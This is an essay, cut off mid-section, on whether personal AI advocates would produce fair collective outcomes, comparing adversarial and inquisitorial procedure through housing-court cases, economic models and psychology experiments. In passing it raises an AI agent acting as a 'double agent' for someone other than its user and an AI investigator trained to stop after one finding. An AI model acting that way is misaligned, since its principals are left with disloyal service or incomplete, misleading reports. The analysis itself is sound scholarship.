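# Would personal AI advocates for everyone produce fair collective outcomes?

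## What are personal AI advocates and neutral arbiters?

A personal AI advocate is an AI system that presents evidence, argues or bargains for one party's interest alone, much as a lawyer or union negotiator does. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A neutral arbiter, which may also be an AI system, has no stake in the result and decides between the parties. Several researchers have proposed personal advocates for everybody, mainly as protection against companies and governments that have powerful AI. Whether people would then reach fair collective decisions is a separate question. Legal scholars have long argued over a version of it, because legal systems differ in how much of a case they leave to the two sides and how much to the judge.

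### One damp flat, three arrangements

A tenant might find black mould on a bedroom wall and want the landlord to remove it and refund part of the rent. The landlord says the tenant dries laundry indoors and never opens a window.

Suppose the tenant and the landlord each have an advocate, who argues before a judge who only listens. The tenant's advocate has to prove that the mould exists and that the building caused it, and the landlord's advocate looks for weaknesses in that proof. If neither side brings a moisture reading, the judge decides without one. Ordinary American housing courts work like this, except that hardly any tenants have an advocate. *Informal, Inquisitorial, and Accurate* (Steinberg, 2017) puts the share of tenants without a lawyer in eviction court at more than 98 percent, and gives the example of a tenant who photographs mildew and then learns in court that the judge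 can't tell what the black smudge is. A personal AI advocate could plausibly help a good deal here by telling the tenant beforehand what would count as proof, though the landlord's advocate would also be collecting evidence about the laundry.

Without a judge, nobody inspects the wall, and the advocates exchange offers until they settle, perhaps on fresh paint and a month's rent, or until one side walks out. Housing courts already rely on something similar. A court may have more than 100 cases on its list in a day, so judges depend on what Steinberg calls "hallway negotiations", in which a landlord's attorney and a tenant without one settle outside the courtroom with no judicial oversight. The terms depend heavily on what each side expects if the talks fail, and a tenant who could lose the flat has more to fear than a landlord who could lose some rent.

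An arbiter could also send someone to check the facts in person. The Housing Conditions Court, which the Superior Court of the District of Columbia created in 2010, does roughly this. The tenant ticks boxes on a form, and a city inspector visits the flat, typically two to three weeks after the first hearing. The inspector looks for every breach of the housing code, including ones the tenant never mentioned. The judge questions both sides and keeps calling them back until the landlord has made the repairs or the parties stop coming. Some parties bring lawyers, but in 327 hearings Steinberg's team never saw anyone call a witness or a lawyer cross-examine an opponent.

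Steinberg also reviewed the court's records in 73 cases. Where the records were complete enough to judge, landlords fixed 92 percent of the alleged defects that the inspector had confirmed and 11 percent of those the inspector had not. Steinberg counts both figures as signs of accuracy. They are striking next to the record of ordinary housing courts, but nearly half the files lacked inspection results, information on repairs, or both. The tenants in this court had also brought the suits themselves, whereas most tenants in ordinary housing courts are defending themselves against eviction, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to procedure. Steinberg accepts that the court's methods are only correlated with its results. Both figures also rely on the inspector's own report to judge accuracy, so they would not reveal whether the inspector had missed a defect, such as a leak behind the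 plaster.

### Who gathers the evidence, and who decides

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures differ in who gathers the evidence and who controls the case. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, and a passive arbiter, who only hears them, decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, an investigating arbiter controls the gathering of evidence and then decides. Because opposing advocates in court also argue before a neutral judge, the choice between these procedures is not a choice between partisans and a neutral judge.

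The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker gave a more general version of this distinction in 1978. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they separated process control from decision control. Process control is control over developing and selecting the information on which the decision will rest. Decision control is the power to dictate the outcome. In an adversarial procedure, the parties have most of the process control and the arbiter has the decision control. An inquisitorial arbiter has both, as do parties who bargain without an arbiter. The parties could also keep only decision control, as when the landlord and tenant let a neutral surveyor establish the cause of the damp and then negotiate who pays.

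Real legal systems mix adversarial and inquisitorial elements. The Housing Conditions Court sits inside an adversarial system, and so do Australia's coroners. The Law Council of Australia's *Inquisitorial and adversarial* (2021) describes coroners' inquests into deaths as the closest the country comes to the inquisitorial model. Mixing can also happen by accident. The barrister Leslie Thomas describes English family courts where people accused of sexual violence have no lawyer, partly because of cuts to legal aid. It would be wrong for them to cross-examine their accusers in person, so the judge sometimes has to ask the questions.

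The inquisitorial label can mislead too. Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, cites research by the legal scholar Jacqueline Hodgson on France, where prosecutors have judicial status and supervise police investigations. Hodgson found prosecutors who stayed in their offices, were responsible for tens of cases at once and reviewed the police file afterwards. That research is about two decades old, and French procedure has since changed. It still illustrates how an official can be in charge of an investigation without finding out much, and the same could be true of an AI arbiter that works only from files other people have prepared.

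### Four ways to be fair

An arrangement can be fair in one sense and unfair in another, so it helps to keep four standards apart.

Accuracy is how often decisions get the facts right or favor the party who is in the right. In the case of the damp flat, an accurate decision correctly identifies whether the water came through the wall or from the laundry.

Distribution is how results fall between strong and weak parties, and it usually takes many cases to see. In a Baltimore survey cited in Steinberg's *A Theory of Civil Problem-Solving Courts* (2018), 78 percent of renters in housing court had serious defects in their homes, yet only 8 percent successfully used those defects as a defence. Steinberg blames three conditions for vulnerable people regularly losing rental and debt cases: they lack lawyers, the courts have too many cases, and companies have captured the small claims process. Part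 of the trouble is resource asymmetry, a difference in the money, computing power, information or organisation that each party can put into a dispute.

Cost here means money and time, whoever bears them, plus computing in the case of AI advocates. Cases in the Housing Conditions Court with full records took 147 days and 5.9 hearings on average, which is quick for a lawsuit but can still mean several lost days of work. Procedure also affects who pays, because a country that gives up partisan advocates has to pay for investigators. Thomas reports an estimate by Richard Lomax, who favours the inquisitorial system, that legal aid in England and Wales costs about 15 times the European median, while police, prosecutors and judges there get significantly less.

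Perceived fairness is how fair a procedure or its result seems to the people affected or to observers. It should be considered separately because people care about more than whether they won. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of research and reported that citizens care enormously about how outcomes are reached.

These standards can conflict even in a dispute about one damp wall. An inspector may identify the cause correctly but leave the tenant feeling that nobody listened. Thibaut and Walker expected this kind of conflict, because they thought parties would see the result as fairer if they controlled the evidence, although evidence from self-interested people may be biased. An informal settlement in the hallway costs little and may satisfy both sides, but the mould may return by spring. A judge who always believed tenants would move money towards the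 weaker side, but would decide wrongly whenever the tenant's laundry had caused the damp.

The Housing Conditions Court has an uneven record by these standards as well. It gets repairs made, but tenants cannot recover what they lost by living with the defects, and it orders rent reductions only against the most stubborn landlords. Steinberg concluded that in eight of the 73 cases, the landlord outlasted a tenant with a valid complaint. Those tenants had come to court for months before they gave up.

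### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of software that represents its user is older than current AI. In 1988 Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf, who helped to invent the internet, described "Knowbots", programs that would move between computer systems carrying out a user's wishes. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, treats Knowbots as the ancestor of a trusted personal AI agent. Whitt wants ordinary people to have agents that can question and contest the decisions companies and governments make with the help of automated systems, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. To do this, an agent needs both the ability to act and a proper relationship with its user, including duties of care and loyalty like those of a lawyer or trustee. Whitt warns that without such duties it may become a "double agent" that claims to represent one person while working for somebody else.

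Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal, from a go-between, who mediates between several, as a matchmaker does. Amazon and Google are self-interested go-betweens that set the terms on which buyers and sellers meet and take value from both. Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which the user rather than a platform controls. If each party had its own representative, the parties could deal with each other directly, and the platform would lose much of its power over them.

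This plan still has a role for neutral institutions. The advocates would need some matchmaking service, and clearinghouses would guard against fraud and collusion between agents. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that advocates would not solve the problems that arise when many agents interact, such as collective action problems, where each party does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off.

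The most ambitious reason for personal advocates comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about the risk that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made human participation necessary. One remedy it suggests is to develop "AI delegates" that advocate for people's interests faithfully and can also keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. The suggestion is a single item in a list and does not describe the institutions in which the delegates would argue or bargain. The same passage warns that making it easier for people to influence large systems is not enough, since it is unclear what it means for such systems to serve individuals. Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's authors, has since argued that delegates would help only at the margin, because companies and states would have stronger ones (*Individual AI representatives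 don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, 2025).

All of these proposals are mainly about power. Their strongest claim is about how outcomes are distributed, since a person with a capable advocate should do better against a large institution than a person without one. Even so, advocates could make decisions less accurate, or more expensive for everyone.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

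Courts offer the best evidence on advocates and arbiters, but a lawsuit is an unusual kind of decision. It normally has two sides and often a disputed fact to settle, while many collective decisions have neither.

Suppose the mould comes from a leaking roof over forty flats, and the repair fund cannot cover everything. If the roof is fixed first, the ground floor goes another winter with a failing boiler. If the boiler is fixed first, the top floor stays wet, and some of its residents may stop paying into the fund, leaving less for later repairs. An inspector can establish that the roof leaks, but not whose repair should come first. Thibaut and Walker called this a conflict of interest, as opposed to a "cognitive conflict", in which everyone gains from finding the right answer. The parties to a conflict of interest will not agree that any one solution is correct, so they judge a decision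 by what each of them gets. Thibaut and Walker put all lawsuits in this class. Sevier disputes that, and the damp flat supports the objection, because the rent dispute depends first on where the water came from.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, called problems like the forty flats "polycentric", or many-centred. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so each painting's proper place depends on where all the others go, and there is no clear issue for either side to argue. Fuller compared such problems to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern rather than doubling each tension. A problem can be polycentric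 with only two parties, as the museums show, though more parties make it harder.

Fuller added that this is a matter of degree. Even a case that seems to involve only two parties can affect others. If a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, and the whole line has similar crossings, the ruling may push the railway to build underpasses everywhere. The construction accidents could then kill more people than the crossings did, and no one in the case represents the construction workers.

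Accuracy is also harder to apply as a standard outside a court. People expect a judge to defend a ruling on general grounds, but they do not expect this of a farmer who swaps spare potatoes for onions. Fuller imagined the farmer defending the deal by saying, "It was good for me and it was good for him." If forty advocates negotiated a repair schedule, there would be no correct schedule to check it against, but the residents could still ask whether it was good for each of them and whether the flats with weaker advocates had to wait longest.

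Fuller saw only two suitable ways to solve a strongly polycentric problem. Somebody with authority over the whole can arrange the parts (managerial direction), or the people affected can bargain (contract). He did not include rulings by a passive judge who listens to arguments and then decides.

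## Why might partisans bring out more truth than a neutral investigator?

Economists have viewed the passive judge more favorably than Fuller did, at least in disputes about a fact, such as the source of the damp. They argue that two people with opposite interests, each trying to win, may together give a judge more of the facts than a neutral official would find, even if the advocates aren't honest. Whether they do depends on how easily people can lie, how much effort or money a search takes, and how well the judge understands the parties' motives. Economists have modeled each of these factors separately, and experimenters have since tested some of the predictions on people.

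### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who relies on people with a stake in the result. These people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. According to the summary of the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), the decision-maker may be sophisticated, and ask why somebody has stayed silent, or unsophisticated, and learn only from what people show.

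A sophisticated judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose a landlord has an inspector's report that lists between zero and five defects, and the judge knows the report exists. A landlord whose report lists no defects will show it, so the judge can infer that a silent landlord has at least one. A landlord with exactly one defect will then show the report too, rather than let the judge assume there are more. The same reasoning applies to a landlord with two defects, then three, then four, so the judge can conclude that a landlord who stays silent has five.

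A naive judge draws no such conclusions, but a second party can help. Suppose the tenant deserves a refund of £600 on the full evidence, and both advocates hold the whole file. If the documents shown so far would lead the judge to award £400, the tenant's advocate gains by producing the rest. If they would lead to £900, the landlord's advocate gains by producing the rest. At any figure other than £600, one side has a reason to show more, so the judge reaches £600 without needing to understand either side's motives.

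Milgrom and Roberts's result requires strict conditions, though. The parties must have the same information and verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and at least one must prefer the decision that a naive judge would reach with all the facts. Opponents don't always meet the last condition. For example, a landlord and tenant in a dispute over mould may both want to keep the court from learning that the tenant is secretly subletting a room to the landlord's cousin.

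The first condition causes more trouble in practice. Tenants in housing court often have little more than a photograph of a black smudge, while the landlord has the maintenance records. The model also doesn't explain why anyone would look for evidence that nobody has yet.

### Paying one person to search for both sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models the search for information. As Beniers and colleagues restate the model, a decision-maker chooses between two opposite changes and the status quo, and has to hire somebody to find the reasons for each change.

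A housing association might be deciding whether to raise its yearly service charge, cut it or leave it alone. The roof may be failing, which would be a reason to raise the charge, and a contractor may have been overcharging, which would be a reason to cut it. These two possibilities are independent, and if both are true they offset each other, so the charge should stay where it is. Investigating either one takes effort that the association cannot observe. An investigation can miss something true, but it never produces proof of something false.

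Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the association cannot write an enforceable contract about the evidence, because outsiders could not verify what the investigator found. The fee has to depend on the decision, which outsiders can see.

A neutral investigator may gain little from searching for reasons on both sides, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each reason has a 50 percent chance of existing and a search finds an existing reason 80 percent of the time, so any one search succeeds 40 percent of the time. The investigator earns a fee if the charge changes in either direction. If she looks into the roof and ignores the contractor, she has a 40 percent chance of the fee. If she looks into both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, because two findings would cancel out and return the association to the status quo. The chance of exactly one success is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or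 48 percent, so the second search adds only eight percentage points.

If each search costs her £100, the fee must reach £1,250 before a second search is worth doing. She then earns £600 on average for £200 of work. Also paying her when the status quo is kept would make things worse, because she could collect that fee without searching.

Suppose the association instead hires two advocates and pays one a fee only if the charge goes up and the other only if it comes down. Each wins when her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which happens 24 percent of the time. A fee of about £417 is therefore enough, on average, to cover the £100 cost of her search. The association pays the two of them £200 on average, a third of what it would pay a neutral investigator for the same evidence.

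The gap widens as searches become more likely to succeed. Once each search succeeds at least half the time, a second search no longer improves the lone investigator's chance of earning a fee, so no fee tied to the decision will persuade her to do both.

The investigator in this model is unbiased and skilled, but finding nothing and finding evidence for both sides lead to the same decision. Once she has evidence for one side, she therefore has a reason not to look for evidence for the other. It is less clear how far this applies to real officials. The Housing Conditions Court's inspectors may be thorough out of routine or professional pride, which the model leaves out. The assumption that pay depends only on the decision seems to matter less than one might expect. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, lets pay depend on the information provided as well, and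 still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Advocates become more expensive when evidence arrives at different times. Beniers and colleagues split the search into two rounds. If the advocate for a higher charge proves in the first round that the roof is failing, the advocate for a lower charge can no longer win a cut. She can only keep the charge where it is, and she will stop searching unless she is paid for that too. But this is another fee she might collect without working. With the numbers above and a cost of £100 per round, the scheme that keeps both advocates searching leaves each of them about £590 better off than her work justifies.

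Letting one side finish before the other begins cuts this excess to about £200, because the association can set the second advocate's fee after seeing what the first one found. However, the decision takes longer. Beniers and colleagues think this saving may explain why governments draw up budgets in sequence, with the spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

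### What silence tells a judge

The landlord could not gain by staying silent about the inspector's report, because the judge knew it existed. Usually a judge cannot tell whether a silent party is hiding evidence or has none. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the two procedures under this kind of uncertainty. Shin makes an assumption that favors the neutral side, that the investigating arbiter is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better. Shin's explanation is that it allows the arbiter to place the burden of proof effectively, that is, to choose well who loses if nobody proves anything.

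In a simplified version of the damp flat example, the wall and the laundry are equally likely causes before anyone gives evidence. The landlord, who has the building's records, has an 80 percent chance of finding proof of the true cause, and the tenant has a 40 percent chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case.

Suppose neither side presents evidence. If the wall is to blame, this happens 60 percent of the time, when the tenant's search fails. If the laundry is to blame, it happens 20 percent of the time, when the landlord's search fails. Silence from both sides is therefore three times as likely when the wall is to blame, so the judge should find for the tenant. That rule gives the wrong answer only when the laundry was the cause and the landlord failed to prove it, which happens in 10 percent of all disputes.

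An investigating judge whose chance of finding the cause was the average of the two parties' chances would find it 60 percent of the time and have to guess in the other 40 percent. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so the error rate would be 20 percent, twice as high.

If the landlord and the tenant each had a 60 percent chance of finding proof, their silence would favour neither side, and the passive judge would also be wrong 20 percent of the time. The whole gain in this example comes from knowing whose silence to distrust. Changing the chances from 60 and 60 to 80 and 40 halves the errors without changing the parties' average information. The working-paper version of the article describes the underlying mechanism as increasing returns. Shin found that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, whereas an investigating arbiter's information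 shows no such pattern.

A judge who misjudges the parties' abilities can make more errors than the neutral investigator. If the tenant lost whenever neither side proved anything, for example, the error rate would rise to 30 percent. Ordinary housing courts do require the tenant to prove the defect, but under these numbers the landlord should have to disprove it.

Parties can also disclose only part of the truth. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, adapt a set-up close to Shin's so that there are either one or two pieces of evidence. The first is suggestive, and the second, if it exists, settles the matter. A party who shows only the first may be hiding the second, and an opponent can try to expose this by cross-examination. But a skilled questioner can also make an honest witness look evasive.

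Fluet and Lanzi found that cross-examination on its own tends to make decisions worse. For a given body of evidence, it leaves the chance of error unchanged but shifts some errors from favouring the witness's side to favouring the questioner's. It also makes a party who gathers evidence less likely to win with it, so both parties gather less. If the witness's own lawyer or the judge can then ask follow-up questions, the error rate for a given body of evidence falls, but the parties still have less reason to gather evidence. Letting advocates attack each other's evidence therefore does not necessarily help the judge, even when they cannot forge any.

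### The case for averaging everything

The models so far treat evidence as proof that either exists or doesn't, but a lot of evidence is noisier. Ten surveyors may give ten different estimates of the same damage, and a partisan will pick the one that best helps their side.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as two ways of estimating a number from evidence. The adversarial parties have better information, while the idealised investigator is neutral. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side (an "extremal" estimator), and the inquisitorial court averages the whole sample. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither regime dominates the other.

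The simplest estimate of this kind is the midpoint between the two sides' best pieces of evidence. Suppose the true figure for some damage is £500, and surveyors' valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £1,000. If ten surveyors report, a neutral investigator averages all ten valuations. In the adversarial court, the tenant's advocate shows the highest, the landlord's advocate shows the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint.

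Both methods are right on average, but the midpoint is more precise. Its typical error (standard deviation) is about £62, against £91 for the average. (On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the average of n valuations is 1/(12n), and that of the midpoint is 1/[2(n + 1)(n + 2)]. With ten valuations these are 1/120 and 1/264.) When valuations are spread evenly between firm limits, the two extremes usually lie close to those limits, so their midpoint is close to the centre, and including the figures in between mostly adds noise.

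This depends on both advocates having seen the same ten valuations. If each commissions five and never sees the other's, the midpoint's typical error rises to about £100, and the neutral average of all ten is more accurate. If each commissions ten, the midpoint is again more accurate, with a typical error of £59 against £65 for the average of all twenty. The even spread of valuations also favours the advocates. If the valuations followed a bell curve, the average would be more precise.

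The midpoint is less accurate when the evidence is skewed. Most repair quotes might be modest, with a few enormous ones. If they follow an exponential distribution, a standard curve of this shape, with a true average of £500, the lowest of ten quotes will be about £50 and the highest about £1,460. The midpoint is then around £757, about 50% too high. Collecting more quotes makes the error larger, because the highest quote keeps rising while the lowest is already near zero. With 100 quotes, the midpoint is close to £1,300. The neutral average stays at £500 however many quotes are collected. A judge could correct for all this, but would need to know a lot, including the shape of the distribution and how many quotes each side had collected.

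The midpoint also favours whoever searches more. If valuations are again evenly spread, and the landlord commissions 20 while the tenant can afford five, the landlord's lowest will average about £48 and the tenant's highest about £833, so the midpoint will average about £440. An investigator who averaged all 25 would still get £500 on average. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reach a related conclusion about criminal trials. In their model, the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas adversarial spending is limited mainly by each person's wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

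However, the neutral average in these examples overstates how well officials would do, because it assumes that the investigator collects as many valuations as the parties would and weights them equally. The French prosecutors Hodgson describes worked from whatever the police happened to send them.

Partisans who share all the evidence can still disagree about what it means. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that hears an interpretation from each side and picks the one that fits better. If the court can always tell which one that is, a side that slants its interpretation would lose to a rival that slanted slightly less. Both sides therefore end up proposing the best interpretation, which is the same one an inquisitorial court would have chosen.

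When the court can make mistakes, the plaintiff's chance of winning in this model is Lₚ^λ / (Lₚ^λ + L_d^λ), where Lₚ and L_d measure how well the plaintiff's and defendant's accounts fit the evidence, and λ (lambda) measures how well the court can tell them apart. If the plaintiff's account fits four times as well, the plaintiff wins 94 percent of the time when λ is 2, 80 percent when it is 1, and half the time when it is 0. Stretching an account now lowers the chance of winning but brings a larger award after a win. Both sides stretch their accounts, often by different amounts, and Froeb and colleagues found that the resulting bias favours the side with the more extreme and less likely account. The bias disappears as the court gets better at judging or as the evidence grows. This is a fairly strong reason for a court that is bad at statistics to appoint a neutral expert.

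### When exaggeration costs money

Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, weigh accuracy against what the parties spend. In their model, the plaintiff and the defendant both know exactly how much one owes the other, but the arbiter knows only what such cases are usually worth. The arbiter also understands the parties' motives and allows for them. Some other economists instead model a trial as a contest in which spending more improves the chance of winning.

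In the first version of the model, nobody can lie and presenting evidence has a fixed cost. If cases are worth £1,000 on average and presenting evidence costs £200, the plaintiff testifies only if the true sum is at least £1,200, and the defendant only if it is £800 or less. Between those figures, both stay silent and the arbiter awards £1,000. The parties therefore spend nothing on evidence when the arbiter's guess is nearly right anyway.

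The inquisitorial arbiter in this model has to decide how many parties to hear before knowing whether the case is unusual. If accuracy matters little, the arbiter hears nobody and saves the expense. If it matters a great deal, the arbiter hears one party every time. Emons and Fluet found that the inquisitorial procedure does better than the adversarial one at both extremes but worse in between.

They then allow the parties to exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. This does not mislead the arbiter, because the arbiter knows what exaggerating costs, works out how much each party will exaggerate and subtracts that amount. The money spent on exaggerating is wasted, but a party cannot save it by being honest, because the arbiter would discount an honest claim too.

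Suppose that exaggerating a claim by £100 costs £50, and exaggerating it by £50 costs £12.50. If the arbiter orders one party to testify alone, that party will exaggerate by £100. If the arbiter orders both to testify, each claim gets half the weight, so each party exaggerates by £50 and the total waste falls from £50 to £25. Hearing the second party is worthwhile if the fixed cost of presenting evidence is below £25.

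The adversarial procedure cannot produce this saving, because when the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, they never both do. Emons and Fluet conclude that if exaggeration is a large part of the cost of testimony, and the arbiter starts out very unsure, the inquisitorial procedure does better however much accuracy matters. This supports neutral investigation less than it might seem to, because their inquisitorial arbiter gathers no evidence and only controls which partisans speak. They add that an arbiter who could refuse testimony, demand it or leave the choice to the parties would get the benefits of both procedures.

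### Which assumptions would hold for AI advocates?

These economists had human lawyers, officials and experts in mind, so applying their results to AI is inference.

The assumption that nobody can forge evidence looks the weakest. Image generators can produce a convincing photograph of a mouldy wall, or of a dry one, for almost nothing. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge settles on £600 because neither side has any useful evidence left to show, but if they could forge evidence, they would always have more. Emons and Fluet's arbiter can see through exaggeration only by knowing what it costs, which doesn't work if lying is free or the arbiter misjudges the cost. Advocates would probably need evidence that is hard to fake, such as bank records sent directly by the bank or readings from an inspector's own moisture meter. The argument for partisans would then depend partly on having neutral people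 to vouch for the evidence.

AI could make it very cheap to search documents. In the service-charge example, if a search costs £1 instead of £100, the neutral investigator costs £6 on average and the two advocates cost £2. Few associations would set up an adversarial system to save £4. But the other half of Dewatripont and Tirole's problem would remain. If AI search also succeeds more than half the time, an investigator whose reward depends on changing the decision still has no reason to look at both sides. AI also does not make physical inspections, such as lifting the floorboards, much cheaper.

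Easier search can reduce or worsen the averaging problem, depending on how the figures are distributed. If valuations are spread evenly between firm limits and one side collects 200 while the other collects 50, the midpoint is about £493. The four-to-one advantage distorts the result much less here than it did at 20 against five. With skewed repair quotes, larger searches would make the midpoint worse.

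Shin's argument might even be stronger if the landlord's and tenant's advocates were the same AI model and could search the same public records. A judge would then have a good idea of what each could have found, and could infer more from an advocate's silence. This would not apply to the landlord's private emails about the wall.

The incentives of an AI investigator are harder to guess. It earns no fee, so the reason Dewatripont and Tirole's investigator neglects one side does not directly apply, but training could create a similar incentive. If developers reward clear, decisive reports, a system may learn to stop after the first strong finding, since a second would make the conclusion less clear. Developers could instead plant evidence on both sides of practice cases and reward the system for finding all of it. They would know what there was to find, so they would avoid the difficulty that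 forced the housing association to pay by decision. If that training carried over to real disputes, one of the main economic reasons for preferring partisans would be much weaker. But an AI advocate earns no fee either, and it would search hard on the tenant's behalf only if its developers had managed to train it to.

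## What have experiments with people found about accuracy and perceived fairness?

Psychologists were testing adversarial and inquisitorial procedures on students more than a decade before Milgrom and Roberts published their model. The best-known experiments come from Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues at the University of North Carolina. According to *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003), Thibaut and Walker concluded that the adversarial procedure is better at establishing facts and combating bias, and that people prefer it regardless of which procedure their own country uses. The conclusion about facts went well beyond the evidence, because the two most relevant experiments did not check whether anyone reached the right answer.

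### One presenter or two

Fuller had argued that a judge who investigates is liable to settle too quickly on a familiar explanation. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether hearing from two opposed sides protects against this. They wrote a case about a tavern brawl in which a man used force against his attacker, and divided it into 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half the opposite.

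College students acted as the judges. To make half of them expect guilt, the researchers first read them a series of other cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. In the adversarial version of the trial, one person read the 25 damaging facts from a table marked "prosecution", and another read the 25 favourable facts from a table marked "defense". In the inquisitorial version, one person read all 50, still in two blocks.

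Students without a prior expectation reached similar decisions under both versions. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more decided against the defendant when one person read all the facts aloud. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's work in 1977, suggest that listeners expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what they hear, but assume a lone presenter is balanced. If so, people may examine a neutral report less critically because they believe it is neutral.

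Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted this result but denied that it showed anything about finding the truth. The researchers gave the students the facts and apparently expected them to assume these were true. The students only had to decide whether the use of force was lawful, not what had happened in the tavern, so the exercise was closer to hearing closing speeches than to hearing evidence. It also had no correct answer. With 25 facts on each side, the students who followed their bias and convicted may have been right. A procedure that reduces wrongful convictions could increase wrongful acquittals by more.

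Damaška's main objection was that nobody in the "inquisitorial" condition investigated anything. In a typical continental trial, the judge reads a file beforehand, lets each witness tell their story and then asks questions. The student judges only listened in both conditions, and the researchers varied only how many people spoke to them. Thibaut and colleagues knew that their simulation was not a pure case, but thought it was fairly close to one.

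Either procedure might have done worse in a more realistic experiment. Damaška points out that a judge needs some theory of the case to ask useful questions, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. The students also didn't face a problem that arises in real adversarial trials, where lawyers interview their witnesses beforehand and a witness may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case.

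Damaška proposed filming a staged crime and showing the film to witnesses. In some trials, lawyers would examine the witnesses in front of a silent judge, and in others the judge would question them. Researchers could then compare each judge's findings with the film.

### How hard advocates look when they are losing

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the advocates instead of the judge. They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case much like the tavern brawl. The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points they believed would affect their earnings. Each fact cost more than the one before, as the last few leads usually do in a real investigation.

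Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled how strong each case looked by making 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought favour that student's side.

Partisans searched more than neutral students only when the facts were unfavourable. When only a quarter of the facts helped their client, they bought 26 on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students who saw the same mix. When the facts were balanced or favourable, both groups bought about the same number. This gives only limited support to the economists' idea that partisans search more. It also isn't a direct test of Dewatripont and Tirole's model, because their neutral investigator neglects one side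 only when her pay depends on the decision.

The partisans then passed on almost no facts that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both. The table gives the approximate percentages of facts for and against one party. Where both attorneys had the same role, the last row repeats the second row from the other party's side.

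| Facts found | Two neutral attorneys | A partisan for each side | A partisan for this party and a neutral attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 36–64 | 33–67 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 64–36 | 88–12 |

When both sides had partisans, the evidence presented was skewed towards the party with the weaker case. The average purchases suggest why. Against a partisan opponent, a partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, or about seven, were helpful. The opponent, with the strong case, bought only 17, of which about 13 were helpful. If each passes on only the helpful facts, 35 percent of what the judge sees favours the weaker side. Had both searched equally hard, that share would have been the original 25 percent, even with both hiding everything unfavourable, so the distortion came mostly from the difference in effort.

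Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this. Suppose the evidence about the damp flat is balanced overall, but the first few documents anybody finds happen to favour the landlord. Neutral investigators would give the judge that skewed sample, whereas a worried tenant's advocate would keep looking and partly correct it. But if the evidence as a whole favours the landlord by three to one, the same effort makes the landlord's case look weaker than it is. Students in the experiment could not find out which was true by searching more, because the share of helpful facts stayed the same however many they bought.

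Partisans would not have given the judge more information either. Every kind of pair presented about 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between the kinds. No judge decided the case, so Lind and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of a decision.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that busy lawyers would behave like these students, who each had only one case. A public defender with a hopeless case might work on a more promising one instead, or try for a plea bargain. AI advocates may differ from both the students and busy lawyers. If searching takes them almost no effort, the advocate with the stronger case has no reason to stop early, and the judge might then see something close to the original mix of evidence.

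The right-hand column of the table is closer to a dispute in which one party has an advocate and a neutral official presents the rest of the evidence. The party with the advocate gained between 8 and 13 percentage points, whether the evidence started out weak or strong. Lind and colleagues thought this arrangement could suit criminal trials if the public wants to give defendants a constant advantage. It would be harder to justify in a dispute over rent.

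### When one party knows the decisive fact

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) ran an experiment that meets Damaška's two main objections. One party deserved to win, so a decision could be right or wrong, and the inquisitorial judge actually investigated. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, though its own experiment is about what parties spend.

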